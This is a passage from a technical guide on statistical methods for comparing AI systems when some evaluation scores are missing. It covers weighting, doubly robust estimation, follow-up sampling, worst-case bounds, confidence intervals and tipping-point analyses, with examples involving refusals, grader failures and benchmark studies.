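With a single yes-or-no feature, the analyst could get the same answer by averaging the ordinary and flagged pairs separately and combining the averages in the proportions 800 to 200. Weighting is more useful when several features matter at once, such as subject and prompt length. The analyst then fits a model that predicts from X whether a pair is complete. Weighting needs only this model, as *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* (Seaman, White and colleagues, 2012) explains. Multiple imputation needs a more complex model, one of the missing values themselves, but it generally makes better use of the data.

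If only one system has missing scores, X can include the other system's score. In an earlier example, an evaluator ran B on every item A got wrong and on half of those A got right, which gave B a false lead of 7.9 points on the complete pairs. Counting a pair twice when A got the item right removes that lead.

### The doubly robust score

A doubly robust score combines weighting with a prediction. Let m(X) be the predicted paired difference for an item with features X, from a model fitted to complete pairs. The corrected difference for each item is

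ψ = m(X) + C × (D − m(X)) / π(X)

For an incomplete item, C is 0, so ψ equals the prediction. For a complete pair, ψ also includes the prediction error divided by π(X). This division enlarges the error so that it also represents similar items with a missing score.

In the example, m is −0.02 for ordinary items and 0.08 for flagged ones. Ordinary items have π = 1, so their ψ is D. A flagged item that A refused has ψ = 0.08, and a flagged item that only A got right has ψ = 0.08 + 0.92/0.4 = 2.38. The analyst runs the usual t-test on all 1,000 values of ψ, even though some lie outside the range from −1 to 1. The standard error is about 1.6 points, compared with 1.4 if no scores were missing.

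This test is valid in large samples if, among items with the same features, D is uncorrelated with whether the pair is complete. The average of C × (D − m(X)) for those items is then π(X) times the average of D − m(X). Dividing by π(X) leaves

E[ψ | X] = m(X) + E[D | X] − m(X) = E[D | X]

and averaging over all items gives E[D], the true gap on the whole test set. This is the covariance condition for complete pairs, applied within each group of similar items.

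The prediction cancels out of this equation, so it can be wrong as long as π is right. If π is wrong but m is right, the prediction errors average zero in every group, and it does not matter how the analyst weights them. Hence the name "doubly robust". With an estimated prediction m̂ and an estimated chance π̂, the bias is

E[ (π − π̂) × (E[D | X] − m̂) / π̂ ]

which multiplies the error in one model by the error in the other. Suppose the analyst estimates that A answers 50% of flagged items instead of 40%, and predicts that A leads by 3 points on them instead of 8. Using the predictions alone gives an overall gap of −1.0 points, weighting alone gives −0.3, and the doubly robust score gives −0.2. If the analyst ignores the flag in both models, the gap is −1.1 points again, as it was on the complete pairs.

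### Fitting the two models

In practice, the analyst has to estimate m and π from the same test set, often with machine learning. Flexible models accept some bias in exchange for less variance, and with weighting alone, that bias passes directly into the estimated gap. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises against combining simple weighting with generic machine learning. The doubly robust score is much less sensitive to small errors in the estimate of m or π.

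The second problem is overfitting. A flexible model can partly memorise the pairs it learned from, which makes its prediction errors on those pairs too small to correct its predictions elsewhere. Cross-fitting avoids this by using different items to fit the models and to calculate ψ:

1. Divide the items at random into, say, five folds, keeping related items together.
2. Set one fold aside and fit both models on the other four.
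3. Use those models to calculate ψ for the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for the other folds, then run the t-test on all the values of ψ.

The models must also be accurate enough. A common benchmark is that each model's typical error should shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so that the product of the two errors shrinks faster than the standard error. Sixteen times as many items should then more than halve each model's error. Ahrens and colleagues warn that machine-learning programs with default settings may not meet this benchmark, and that it is often hard to tell whether they do. In their reanalysis of a study of online jobs, which used the text of the job advertisements as X, the results varied substantially between reasonable choices of model.

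Using the prompt text as X could cause the same difficulty. With 1,000 items, a few recorded categories may be safer than a flexible model of the text. If the text is necessary, the analyst should try several models and random fold splits, and report how much the result changes.

### Why π(X) must exceed zero

Weighting is possible only when there are complete pairs to weight. The next table varies the share of flagged items that A refuses. The systems are equally good in every row, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

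| Flagged items A refuses | Flagged pairs left | Weight of each | Gap on complete pairs | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 80 | 2.5 | −1.1 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 20 | 10 | −1.8 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | −2.0 | 6.4 |
| 100% | 0 | – | −2.0 | No correction possible |

When A refuses 99% of flagged items, the result depends heavily on two pairs, each counting as 100 items. The standard error is large, and it is also unreliable because the normal approximation does not work with so few pairs. When A refuses all flagged items, π is zero for those items, and the recorded scores contain no information about how A would have done on them.

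Statisticians call the requirement that π(X) exceed zero "positivity" or "overlap". *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning* (Kennedy, 2022) lists both it and missing at random (MAR) as conditions for recovering the mean of a partly missing outcome. MAR alone is not enough, because the scores in the last row of the table are also MAR.

Software may still return an answer. A prediction model fitted without any flagged pairs might apply the 2-point deficit on ordinary items to flagged ones too. Each flagged item then gets ψ = −0.02, and the t-test gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. This is smaller than the standard error would be with no missing scores, because the 200 identical predictions have no spread.

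Filters that block whole subjects create this problem. On the DISCERN research benchmark, Claude Fable 5 answered some tasks and refused others in only 4 of the 32 families, so weighting by family could help only in those 4. An analyst who used the broader level of the task as X might not notice the problem, because Fable 5 has some scores at every level. But weighting by level would use scores on gene expression tasks to represent tasks on protein structure.

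Adding detail to X makes it more plausible that completeness is unrelated to D among similar items, but also more likely that some kinds of item have no complete pairs. An analyst should count the complete pairs of each kind before fitting a model. When X has many features, a histogram of the estimated chances of completeness helps. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by deployed language models, plots the estimated chance of refusal separately for conversations in which the model did and did not refuse. If the two histograms overlap widely, both outcomes occur among conversations with similar features. An analyst whose histograms hardly overlap can still compare the systems on the kinds of item that A sometimes answers, but should say that the result covers only those.

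### When items come in groups

The t-test on ψ assumes that items are independent, just as the test on D does. If items come in groups, the analyst can use the same clustered standard error as before, with ψ in place of D.

Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) developed the theory for this case in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*. They consider users who rate only some of a language model's answers. They treat each user as a group because one person's questions and ratings tend to be related. They estimate the average rating with a doubly robust score and use a variance formula that is equivalent to the clustered standard error when groups have equal sizes. They estimate one average, but the same method applies to a paired comparison if D replaces the rating.

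They prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples even if the groups grow with the data, as long as there are many groups and none contains too large a share of the data.

One simulation generated 500 sets of 10,000 scores for each group size tested, which ranged from 2 or 3 to 100. The 95% intervals contained the true average about 95% of the time with the clustered formula, but less often with the ordinary one. Ignoring the groups is therefore unsafe even after correcting for missing scores.

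Another simulation tested the methods with wrong models. The true average was 5, and a "wrong" model used a straight line where the real relationship was curved. With 100 groups of 100 scores, the mean squared errors were as follows:

| Correct model | Prediction alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Prediction only | 0.06 | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Weighting only | 2.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
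| Neither | 2.06 | 2.69 | 2.58 |

The doubly robust estimate was accurate whenever at least one of the two models was correct. When both were wrong, its typical error was about 1.6, and it did slightly worse than the prediction alone. The grouping of the scores affected this estimate's error too. When Zeng and colleagues divided the 10,000 scores into 1,000 groups of 10, the mean squared error with correct models fell from 0.056 to 0.023.

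Zeng and colleagues also used real ratings from OpenAssistant, a public collection of 81,937 messages in 9,808 conversation trees. People had rated the messages for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. The researchers deleted some of these ratings, with a probability that depended on the message's content, and tried to recover the original averages. Intervals based only on the remaining ratings did not contain the original averages. The doubly robust estimates were closer, but for humour, the interval calculated without accounting for the groups still missed the original average, while the clustered interval contained it.

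In another test, the chance of a missing rating depended on the earlier conversation, so X was a numerical summary of the conversation up to that message. The correction brought the estimates closer to the true values for every rating except creativity. Allowing for the groups made the intervals at least 10% wider.

These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the correction would work when people choose to skip ratings. The researchers deleted ratings using the same features that they gave the estimator, so the main assumption was guaranteed to hold. Real users may skip a rating for reasons that nobody recorded, such as irritation with a wrong answer.

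### A second grader's scores as predictors

When a grader returns no verdict, a second grader can score the saved answers. If it scores both systems on every item, the difference between its two scores can be part of X. The second grader doesn't need to be accurate. If it always favours A by 0.1, for example, the prediction model can estimate this bias from the complete pairs and subtract it.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) use this approach for human raters who may decline to rate sensitive material. They have a language model rate each output as a person with certain characteristics would, and use its ratings to help predict the missing human ones. Prediction-powered inference, a popular way to combine a few human ratings with many from a model, assumes that ratings are missing completely at random (MCAR). In partly simulated data, the doubly robust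 intervals remained valid under stronger selection than intervals from two prediction-powered methods.

The main risk is that both graders have trouble with the same outputs. In the dental coaching study, for example, Gemma failed more often on answers that the token limit had cut off. If a second grader also failed on those answers, its scores would be missing where the analyst most needs them. If it scored those answers but misjudged them, the prediction model would be wrong on the missing items, and the analyst might not be able to detect the error from the complete pairs.

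Two graders can also be less independent than they appear. In *RAW*, a language model labels whether each conversation contains a refusal, and a second classifier, WildGuard, supplies the label when a content filter blocks the language model. *RAW* checks its results by using WildGuard's labels for every conversation. But on the blocked conversations, both sets of labels come from WildGuard, so their agreement is not evidence that the labels are right.

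A second grader can sometimes help even when scores are missing not at random (MNAR). Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, assume that, given an item's true score, the second grader's score is unrelated to whether the true score is missing. This assumption narrows the range of possible averages but does not generally give a single estimate. It fails if a garbled answer prevents the first grader from reaching a verdict and also makes the second grader too harsh.

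### Scoring a random sample of the missing items

The methods so far rely on an assumption about why scores are missing. An evaluator who can still obtain the missing scores can avoid this assumption by scoring a random sample of the items that lack them. This is called follow-up sampling, or double sampling, and survey research on it dates back to at least 1946.

Suppose A and B answer 1,000 items and both would score 74%, but the grader returns no verdict on half of A's wrong answers. As with selective refusals, 870 complete pairs remain, A alone is right on 100 of them and B alone on 50, and A has a false lead of 5.7 points. The evaluator picks 26 of the 130 missing items at random and grades them by hand. On average, B alone is right on 10 of these and neither system on 16. Each hand-graded item represents five missing ones, so the estimated gap is

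(100 − 50 − 5 × 10) / 1,000 = 0

The scores are MNAR, and no recorded feature explains the grader's failures, but 26 extra gradings are enough to remove the bias. This works because the evaluator chose the sample, so the chance of observing D is known. It is 1 for items that already had both scores and 0.2 for the rest. In the doubly robust formula, C now marks every item with both scores after the follow-up, and X includes whether the item was missing a score at first.

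In this example, weighting alone gives a standard error of about 2.0 points. A doubly robust score that uses the average difference on missing items as its prediction reduces this to 1.8. If every item had a score, the standard error would be 1.4. If a second grader's scores explained 70% of the variation in D among the missing items, it would be about 1.5. If those scores were useless, the test would lose precision but remain valid in large samples.

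Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes planning evaluations this way from the start. A language model rates all N items, and people rate a random n of them. Let n* be the number of human ratings the study would need without the language model, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings explain. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the required number of human ratings:

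n = N / ( 1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²) )

If n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, a study with 2,000 model ratings needs only 65 human ratings, and one with 400 model ratings needs about 93. However many items the model rates, the number of human ratings, n, cannot fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. A poor grader reduces n only slightly. When n* is 100 and R² is 0.1, increasing the model ratings from 200 to 400 lowers n only from 95 to 92.

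People can also rate more of the items on which the model is less reliable. Kim gives an example with two sets of 500 items, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The design that needs the fewest ratings has people rate 33 items from the first set and 61 from the second. Those 94 ratings give the same precision as about 101 spread evenly. A poor allocation would need many more ratings, since rating 150 items from the first set and 45 from the second is no more precise.

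For a paired comparison, R² must describe how well the second grader predicts D. A grader that can tell easy items from hard ones can predict each system's score fairly well but still be poor at judging which system did better on a given item. Kim also warns that a pilot study may overestimate R², which would lead the evaluator to plan too few human ratings. The approach treats human ratings as correct, which is doubtful if experts often disagree.

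### Which missing scores can an evaluator recover?

Follow-up sampling has two requirements, which *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) sets out for medical records. Every missing item must have some chance of a follow-up score, and among similar missing items, whether a score is obtained must be unrelated to its value. In the paper's example, a study of weight after bariatric surgery, some patients leave their health plan before researchers can record the outcome. Researchers can read a patient's chart without the patient's cooperation, but a telephone survey requires it, and patients who decline to answer may have different outcomes from those who agree.

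When a grader fails, a person can still read the saved output, as with the charts. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports that the grader refused to score two of the six safety items in a Portuguese benchmark, whatever the answer was. π was therefore zero on those items, and no weighting of the other four could make up for the missing scores. Hand-grading could supply them, and with so few items it would make sense to grade every answer by hand. The refusals had silently reduced the number of scored items in eight of the project's earlier reports, which the researchers then corrected.

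The right follow-up depends on how the grader failed. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as graders, records refusals separately from malformed outputs and keeps the raw text of both. An analyst can often recover a malformed verdict from its text. *JudgeSense* also measures how often paraphrasing a prompt affects whether the grader gives a verdict. Paraphrasing may therefore recover some refused verdicts, but people should grade a random sample of any items the grader still refuses.

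The evaluator can also rerun a random sample of the crashed items, or all of them if that is cheap, provided the crashes had nothing to do with how the attempts were going. If failing attempts crash more often, rerunning only the crashed items inflates the system's score, just as selective retries do.

A better design is to raise the memory or time limit and rerun a random sample of all the items, including those that finished the first time. The new scores are the outcomes, and the first run's results can be used as predictors. This measures performance under the new limit, which may differ from performance under the old one.

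If A refuses an item every time it is asked, the evaluator cannot get a score for that item by asking again. If A answers some of the refused items on a second attempt, those items are not a random sample of the refusals, and A may do unusually well or badly on them. An evaluator with access to the same model without its filter would need to run only a random sample of the refused items.

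## What can be concluded without assumptions about the missing scores?

Because every score lies between 0 and 1, an analyst can calculate how much the missing scores could matter without recovering them. Setting system A's missing scores to 0 and system B's to 1 gives the lowest possible value of A's lead over B on the whole test set, and doing the reverse gives the highest. If A is significantly ahead even in its worst case, that conclusion holds regardless of why the scores are missing.

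### The range of possible gaps

Let m_A be the share of items on which A lacks a score, and m_B the share on which B does. A's mean over all items has a part from recorded scores, E(R_A × Y_A), and a part from missing scores. The second part is 0 if all the missing answers were wrong and m_A if they were all right. The same is true of B, so the gap is lowest when A's missing scores are all 0 and B's are all 1:

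lowest gap = E(R_A × Y_A) − E(R_B × Y_B) − m_B

It is highest in the opposite case:

highest gap = E(R_A × Y_A) − E(R_B × Y_B) + m_A

The range is therefore m_A + m_B wide, the sum of the two missing rates. An item that neither system completed counts in both rates, so it widens the range twice as much as an item missing only one score. Refusals that are defined as failures don't widen the range, because they already have a score.

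Economists call this approach partial identification. Charles Manski has developed it since 1989, partly with Joel Horowitz. The range cannot be narrower without further assumptions, because every gap inside it fits the recorded scores equally well.

Take the earlier case in which A alone lacks a score on 80 of 1,000 items and B alone on 10. Among the 910 complete pairs, only A is right on 115 and only B on 70, so A leads by 4.9 points and the paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.001. B is right on 50 of the 80 items that A is missing, and A is right on 6 of the 10 that B is missing. The next table adds up A's score minus B's score over each group of items:

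| Items | Number | Worst case for A | Best case for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores recorded | 910 | +45 | +45 |
| Only A's score missing | 80 | −50 | +30 |
| Only B's score missing | 10 | −4 | +6 |
| All items | 1,000 | −9 | +81 |

The difference over all items lies between −0.9 and 8.1 points, so we can't tell from the data alone which system is ahead, even on these 1,000 items. If scores went missing at the same rates, a larger test set would reduce sampling noise but leave the range 9 points wide.

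Other comparisons have much narrower or wider ranges. In the *EHR-Bench* task on job advertisements, MiniMax-M3 was missing one of 1,064 scores, so the range was only 0.1 points wide and the missing score could not reverse Claude Opus 5's lead of about 3 points. Claude Fable 5 had scores on only 9.1% of DISCERN's hypothesis-generation tasks, so any comparison with another model on those tasks has a range more than 90 points wide.

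### A t-test that is valid whatever the cause

To test whether A is better than B on similar items in general, the analyst fills the gaps against A and runs a one-sided t-test. Each missing score of A becomes 0 and each missing score of B becomes 1, which gives a new difference for every item:

D_low = R_A × Y_A − (R_B × Y_B + 1 − R_B)

The proof that this controls the Type I error rate is short. Suppose that A is not better, so that E[D] ≤ 0. D_low is never larger than D on any item, so

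E[D_low] ≤ E[D] ≤ 0

D_low has no missing values, so the t-test on it is an ordinary test with complete data. If the items are independent and the sample is large enough, a one-sided test at level α finds the mean of D_low significantly positive with probability at most α when the true mean is zero or below. The analyst therefore wrongly declares A better with probability at most α, regardless of why scores are missing.

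(The proof compares means because the t statistics themselves need not be in the same order. Lowering one unusually high difference can shrink the standard deviation enough to raise t.)

In the example, D_low is 1 on 115 items and −1 on 124, so t is −0.58 and the one-sided p-value is 0.72. With right-or-wrong scores, the analyst can also apply a one-sided exact McNemar test to these two counts. This test is valid for any number of independent items.

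For a two-sided test, the analyst also fills in the missing scores with the values least favorable to B and tests whether B is better. The two-sided p-value is twice the smaller of the two one-sided p-values, capped at 1. If the systems are equally good, each one-sided test at level α/2 has at most an α/2 chance of a false positive, so the chance that either test gives one is at most α. Here the two-sided p-value is 1, compared with 0.001 on the complete pairs.

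A p-value of 1 does not mean that the systems are equal. *Exact Bounds of Spearman's footrule in the Presence of Missing Data* (2025) explains how to read a similar test of whether two variables are related. If the test rejects, every possible set of missing values would give a significant result. If it fails to reject, either no set would give a significant result, or some would and others would not. The example is the second case, because filling every gap in A's favour gives a p-value far below 0.001.

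### What the guarantee costs

The worst-case test loses power quickly. Suppose that A is truly right on 76% of items and B on 72%, as in the first worked example, and that A loses some scores at random. The test on complete pairs is then valid too, so the two are directly comparable. With 1,000 items, the chances of finding A significantly better in a two-sided test at the 5% level are:

| A's scores missing | Complete pairs | Worst-case test |
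|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 81% |
| 1% | 81% | 62% |
| 2% | 80% | 40% |
| 5% | 79% | 3% |

The test counts each of A's missing scores as a wrong answer, which lowers A's number of right answers by 0.76 on average. When 5.3% of A's scores are missing, this reduction equals A's 4-point lead. If more are missing, no number of items will reliably produce a significant result.

Worst-case tests also exist for two separate samples. *On two-sample testing for data with arbitrarily missing values* (Zeng, Adams and Bodenham, 2024) presents one that replaces values with their ranks, and calculates how much data can be missing before a significant result becomes impossible. Ranks are useful when measurements have no upper or lower limit, since a single missing value could then move an average by any amount. The test gains power when the values do have known limits, as scores do. In the paper's simulations,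 power was typically good with 10% to 20% of the data missing. But a test can tolerate less missing data when the difference is smaller, and it can tolerate little when the gap between AI systems is four points.

A companion paper, *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data* (2024), extends the idea to any difference between two distributions, even when their means are equal. Its permutation test compares the lowest possible value of the statistic on the real data with the highest possible value on each shuffled version. The resulting p-value equals or slightly exceeds the largest one that the missing values could produce. The paper also shows that when values are missing not at random, ignoring just 5% of them can push the Type I error rate towards 100% as the sample grows, which this more cautious test can prevent.

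### Imbens and Manski's confidence intervals

The range from −0.9 to 8.1 points describes these 1,000 items. An interval for the gap on all similar items must also allow for sampling noise. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors gives −3.9 to 11.0 points. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) explains that earlier intervals by Horowitz and Manski aimed to cover the entire range with a fixed probability. But an analyst usually wants to cover the true gap, which is only one point in the range, and a shorter interval can do this.

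The true gap can be close to only one end of a wide range. If it is at the lower end, the interval will miss it only if the estimate of that end is too high by more than the margin added there. A margin of 1.645 standard errors keeps the chance of this at 5%. The same applies at the upper end. In the example, this margin gives an interval from −3.4 to 10.5 points.

Always using 1.645 would cause a strange problem. If one score out of 1,000 were missing and the standard error were 1.4 points, the interval would be about 4.7 points wide, but with no missing scores the standard interval would be about 5.5 points wide. Losing a score would seem to make the result more precise, and the interval would contain the true gap only about 90% of the time. Imbens and Manski therefore let the multiplier c depend on the width of the range, w:

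lowest gap − c × SE_low to highest gap + c × SE_high

where SE_low and SE_high are the standard errors of the two ends, and c solves

Φ(c + w / SE_max) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

with SE_max the larger of the two standard errors. When w is zero, c is 1.96. With a standard error of 1.4 points, c falls to about 1.92 with one missing score, 1.72 with ten and 1.65 with thirty.

Stoye (2007) pointed out in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* that the general proof relies on a hidden assumption that the estimate of the width is unusually precise when the width is close to zero. Missing scores satisfy this assumption because the width is a sum of missing rates, and a rate close to zero varies very little between test sets.

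The interval also gives a slightly more powerful two-sided test, which rejects equal means whenever the interval excludes zero. When the range is wide, the test's cutoff is 1.645 instead of 1.96. In the example, the test still would not reject equal means despite A's lead, because the range itself includes zero.

### How many missing answers would A need to get right?

A tipping-point analysis measures how far the missing scores would have to depart from expectations to change the conclusion. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* (2026) describes a two-way version from the evoke and evoke+ drug trials, which systematically varied the assumptions about missing data to find the combinations that would overturn the result.

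The main unknown in the example is how many of A's 80 missing answers would have been right. For the next table, we assume that B would have got all ten of its missing answers right, which is the worst case for A. We also assume that A would have been right at the same rate on the 50 of these items that B got right as on the 30 that B got wrong.

| A's missing answers that are right | Gap over all items (points) | p |
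|---|---|---|
| 0 of 80 | −0.9 | 0.56 |
| 9 of 80 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| 38 of 80 | 2.9 | 0.056 |
| 39 of 80 | 3.0 | 0.047 |
| 50 of 80 | 4.1 | 0.006 |

A's lead remains significant if at least 39 (49%) of the 80 answers are right. The assumption about overlap matters little, since other ways of spreading A's right answers over the items keep the threshold between 37 and 41. Assuming B would have got six of its ten missing answers right, instead of all ten, lowers the threshold to 35.

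As the missing scores are assumed to be worse, a lead loses significance well before it reaches zero, so an analyst should report both tipping points. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* (2026) used a simulated patient registry and made the treatment group's missing outcomes progressively worse than predicted. The treatment effect stopped being significant at a penalty of about 4.7 points and reached zero at 7.2. To judge whether 7.2 was plausible, the paper compared it with the observed differences between responders and nonresponders, which corresponded to 4 to 6 points.

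Whether 39 out of 80 is plausible for A depends on why the scores are missing. B got 50 of these items right, so the result would lose significance only if A were almost 14 percentage points less accurate than B on them. If a filter blocked the prompts before A saw them, such a large deficit would be surprising, unless A is weak in the filtered subject. If A ran out of memory while failing, as in most of the crashes in Anthropic's memory tests, the deficit would be quite likely. Unreadable verdicts are less worrying, since about 65% of MiniMax-M3's unreadable verdicts in *EHR-Bench* were right.

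A shortcut gives a rough tipping point without filling in any scores. Let τ be the lead on complete pairs, SE its standard error and f the share of incomplete items. If A's lead on the incomplete items differs from τ by Δ, the overall lead is τ + fΔ. Setting this equal to 1.96 × SE gives

Δ = (1.96 × SE − τ) / f

*Patient stratification for determining optimal second and third line therapy*, a report on the TriMaster trial of diabetes drugs, based its tipping point on the same three quantities. In the example, τ is 4.9 points, SE is 1.5 and f is 0.09, so Δ is about −23. A would have to trail by about 18 points on the 90 incomplete items, which agrees well with the table.

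### Worst-case bounds in the Artificial Societies Benchmark

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, September 2026) applied these bounds to language models. It tested whether models can stand in for human survey respondents. In one part, nine models received profiles of 430 real people and predicted how each person had answered questions about judgement and decisions. The researchers scored each prediction by its error, from 0 to 1.

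Each model received six kinds of profile, ranging from demographic facts alone to a survey history with a summary of the person's self-description. The six kinds form 15 pairs, so nine models with two runs each gave 270 paired comparisons. Each comparison uses a single model, so the two kinds of profile take the place of systems A and B.

In their main analysis, Chidichimo and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered validly with both profiles. In their worst-case analysis, they kept every recorded error and let each missing one be anything from 0 to 1. They resampled the 430 people 500 times and recalculated both ends of the resulting range each time. The interval they call an envelope runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lower end to the 97.5th percentile of the upper end. It resembles the wider kind of interval with 1.96 standard errors at each end.

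| Analysis | Comparisons in which the result excludes zero |
|---|---|
| Complete pairs, with sampling noise | 117 of 270 |
| Worst-case range, without sampling noise | 256 of 270 |
| Worst-case range, with sampling noise | 102 of 270 |

Missing answers alone could rarely have reversed the direction of a difference among these 430 people. But in the main analysis, 117 differences had intervals that excluded zero, and 15 of those intervals included zero once the researchers allowed for both missing answers and sampling noise.

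For example, adding the survey history and the summary to the demographic facts increased Mistral Small's error by 0.015 in the first run. The worst-case range was 0.008 to 0.019, so the profile made predictions worse in this sample whatever the missing answers were. The range is only 0.011 wide because the missing rates for the two profiles added up to about 1%. The envelope, which also allows for sampling noise, ran from −0.005 to 0.032, so the direction is uncertain beyond this sample. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved by 0.047 with the same extra information, and its envelope was entirely on the side of improvement in both runs.

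These bounds account for missing answers, but not for the 82 of the original 512 people who were excluded because their summaries failed an accuracy check. Bounds also wouldn't help with questions that a model hardly ever answers. On a personality test, Gemma was supposed to rate how well the phrase "Tell the truth" described a person. In 478 of 512 requests, it apparently took the phrase as an instruction and asked for a phrase to rate, so bounds on its average rating would cover 93% of the scale.

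### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

Medical researchers have tested how often published results would remain significant in the worst case. Akl, Briel and colleagues (2012), in *Potential impact on estimated treatment effects of information lost to follow-up*, reviewed trials with significant results from five leading medical journals. Among trials that had lost track of some patients, the median loss was 6%. When the reviewers assumed that every lost patient in the treatment group had the bad outcome and that no lost patient in the control group did, 58% of the trials lost significance. A similar review, *Bias and Loss to Follow‐Up in Cardiovascular Randomized Trials* (2020), found that 33% of 91 trials lost significance.

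Akl and colleagues call this scenario "extreme and generally unrealistic", although they accept it as a check on robustness. They also tried assumptions they considered more plausible, in which the rate of bad outcomes among lost patients was a fixed multiple of the rate among other patients. The highest multiple was 5, which came from a study that traced people who had dropped out of HIV treatment programmes in Africa. Under these assumptions, between 0% and 33% of trials lost significance, depending on the multiples used. In the cardiovascular review, the range was 2% to 16%.

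The objection is therefore fair. The worst case requires A to be wrong on all of A's missing items and B to be right on all of B's, and few real causes would produce both. A test that misses most true differences is also little use for choosing a system. Even so, *When and how should multiple imputation be used for handling missing data* (2017), a guide for clinical trials, recommends calculating both extremes to show how much uncertainty the missing data cause.

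The extremes may also be more plausible for AI systems than for patients, because one mechanism can affect every missing item in the same way. Nearly all the runs that crash may be failures, and nearly all the questions that a filter blocks may be ones the model could answer. An analyst who prefers a narrower range should therefore state the limits it depends on and give evidence for them.

Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, show how much such limits can achieve. In their example, about 21% of outcomes are missing and a treatment truly raises the risk of an outcome by 17 percentage points:

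| Assumption about the missing outcomes | Possible effect (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −7 to 35 |
| Risk at least as high as among observed outcomes | 0 to 33 |
| The same, and at most 80% of the missingness is informative | 3 to 29 |
| Risk between a third and three times that of observed outcomes | 4 to 29 |
| The same, and at most 80% of the missingness is informative | 6 to 26 |

("Informative" missingness is the part that may be MNAR.)

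Rubinstein and colleagues suggest basing the limits on expert knowledge or data, or showing the results for a grid of limits. When no limit is defensible, they suggest making as few assumptions as possible. Some assumptions that sound useful do not address the main threat. In the example with 1,000 items, assuming that both systems do worse on their missing items than on their recorded ones would not guarantee A's lead, because A might still be wrong on all 80.

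A limit on the difference between the systems is more useful. If A's accuracy on its 80 missing items is within 10 percentage points of B's, A would get between 42 and 58 of them right. The range for A's lead then narrows to between 3.3 and 5.9 points, even with no limit on B's ten missing answers, and the lead is significant at the lower end (p = 0.03). With a limit of 20 percentage points, the lower end is 2.5 points and is not significant (p = 0.10). The analyst could support the tighter limit by showing that the systems differ by less than 10 points in every subject with complete pairs. This evidence would be weak if A refused every item in a subject and so has no scores there.

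Evidence about why scores are missing can be more useful than an assumed limit. Suppose the analyst finds from the logs that a server outage, unrelated to the items or answers, caused 60 of A's 80 missing scores. The analyst can drop those 60 items, which leaves 940. Suppose also that B was right on 12 of the 20 items for which A's score is still missing. In the worst case for A, it would have failed all 20 of those items and B would have got all ten of its own missing items right. A would still lead by (45 − 12 − 4)/940, or 3.1 points, which is statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.04).
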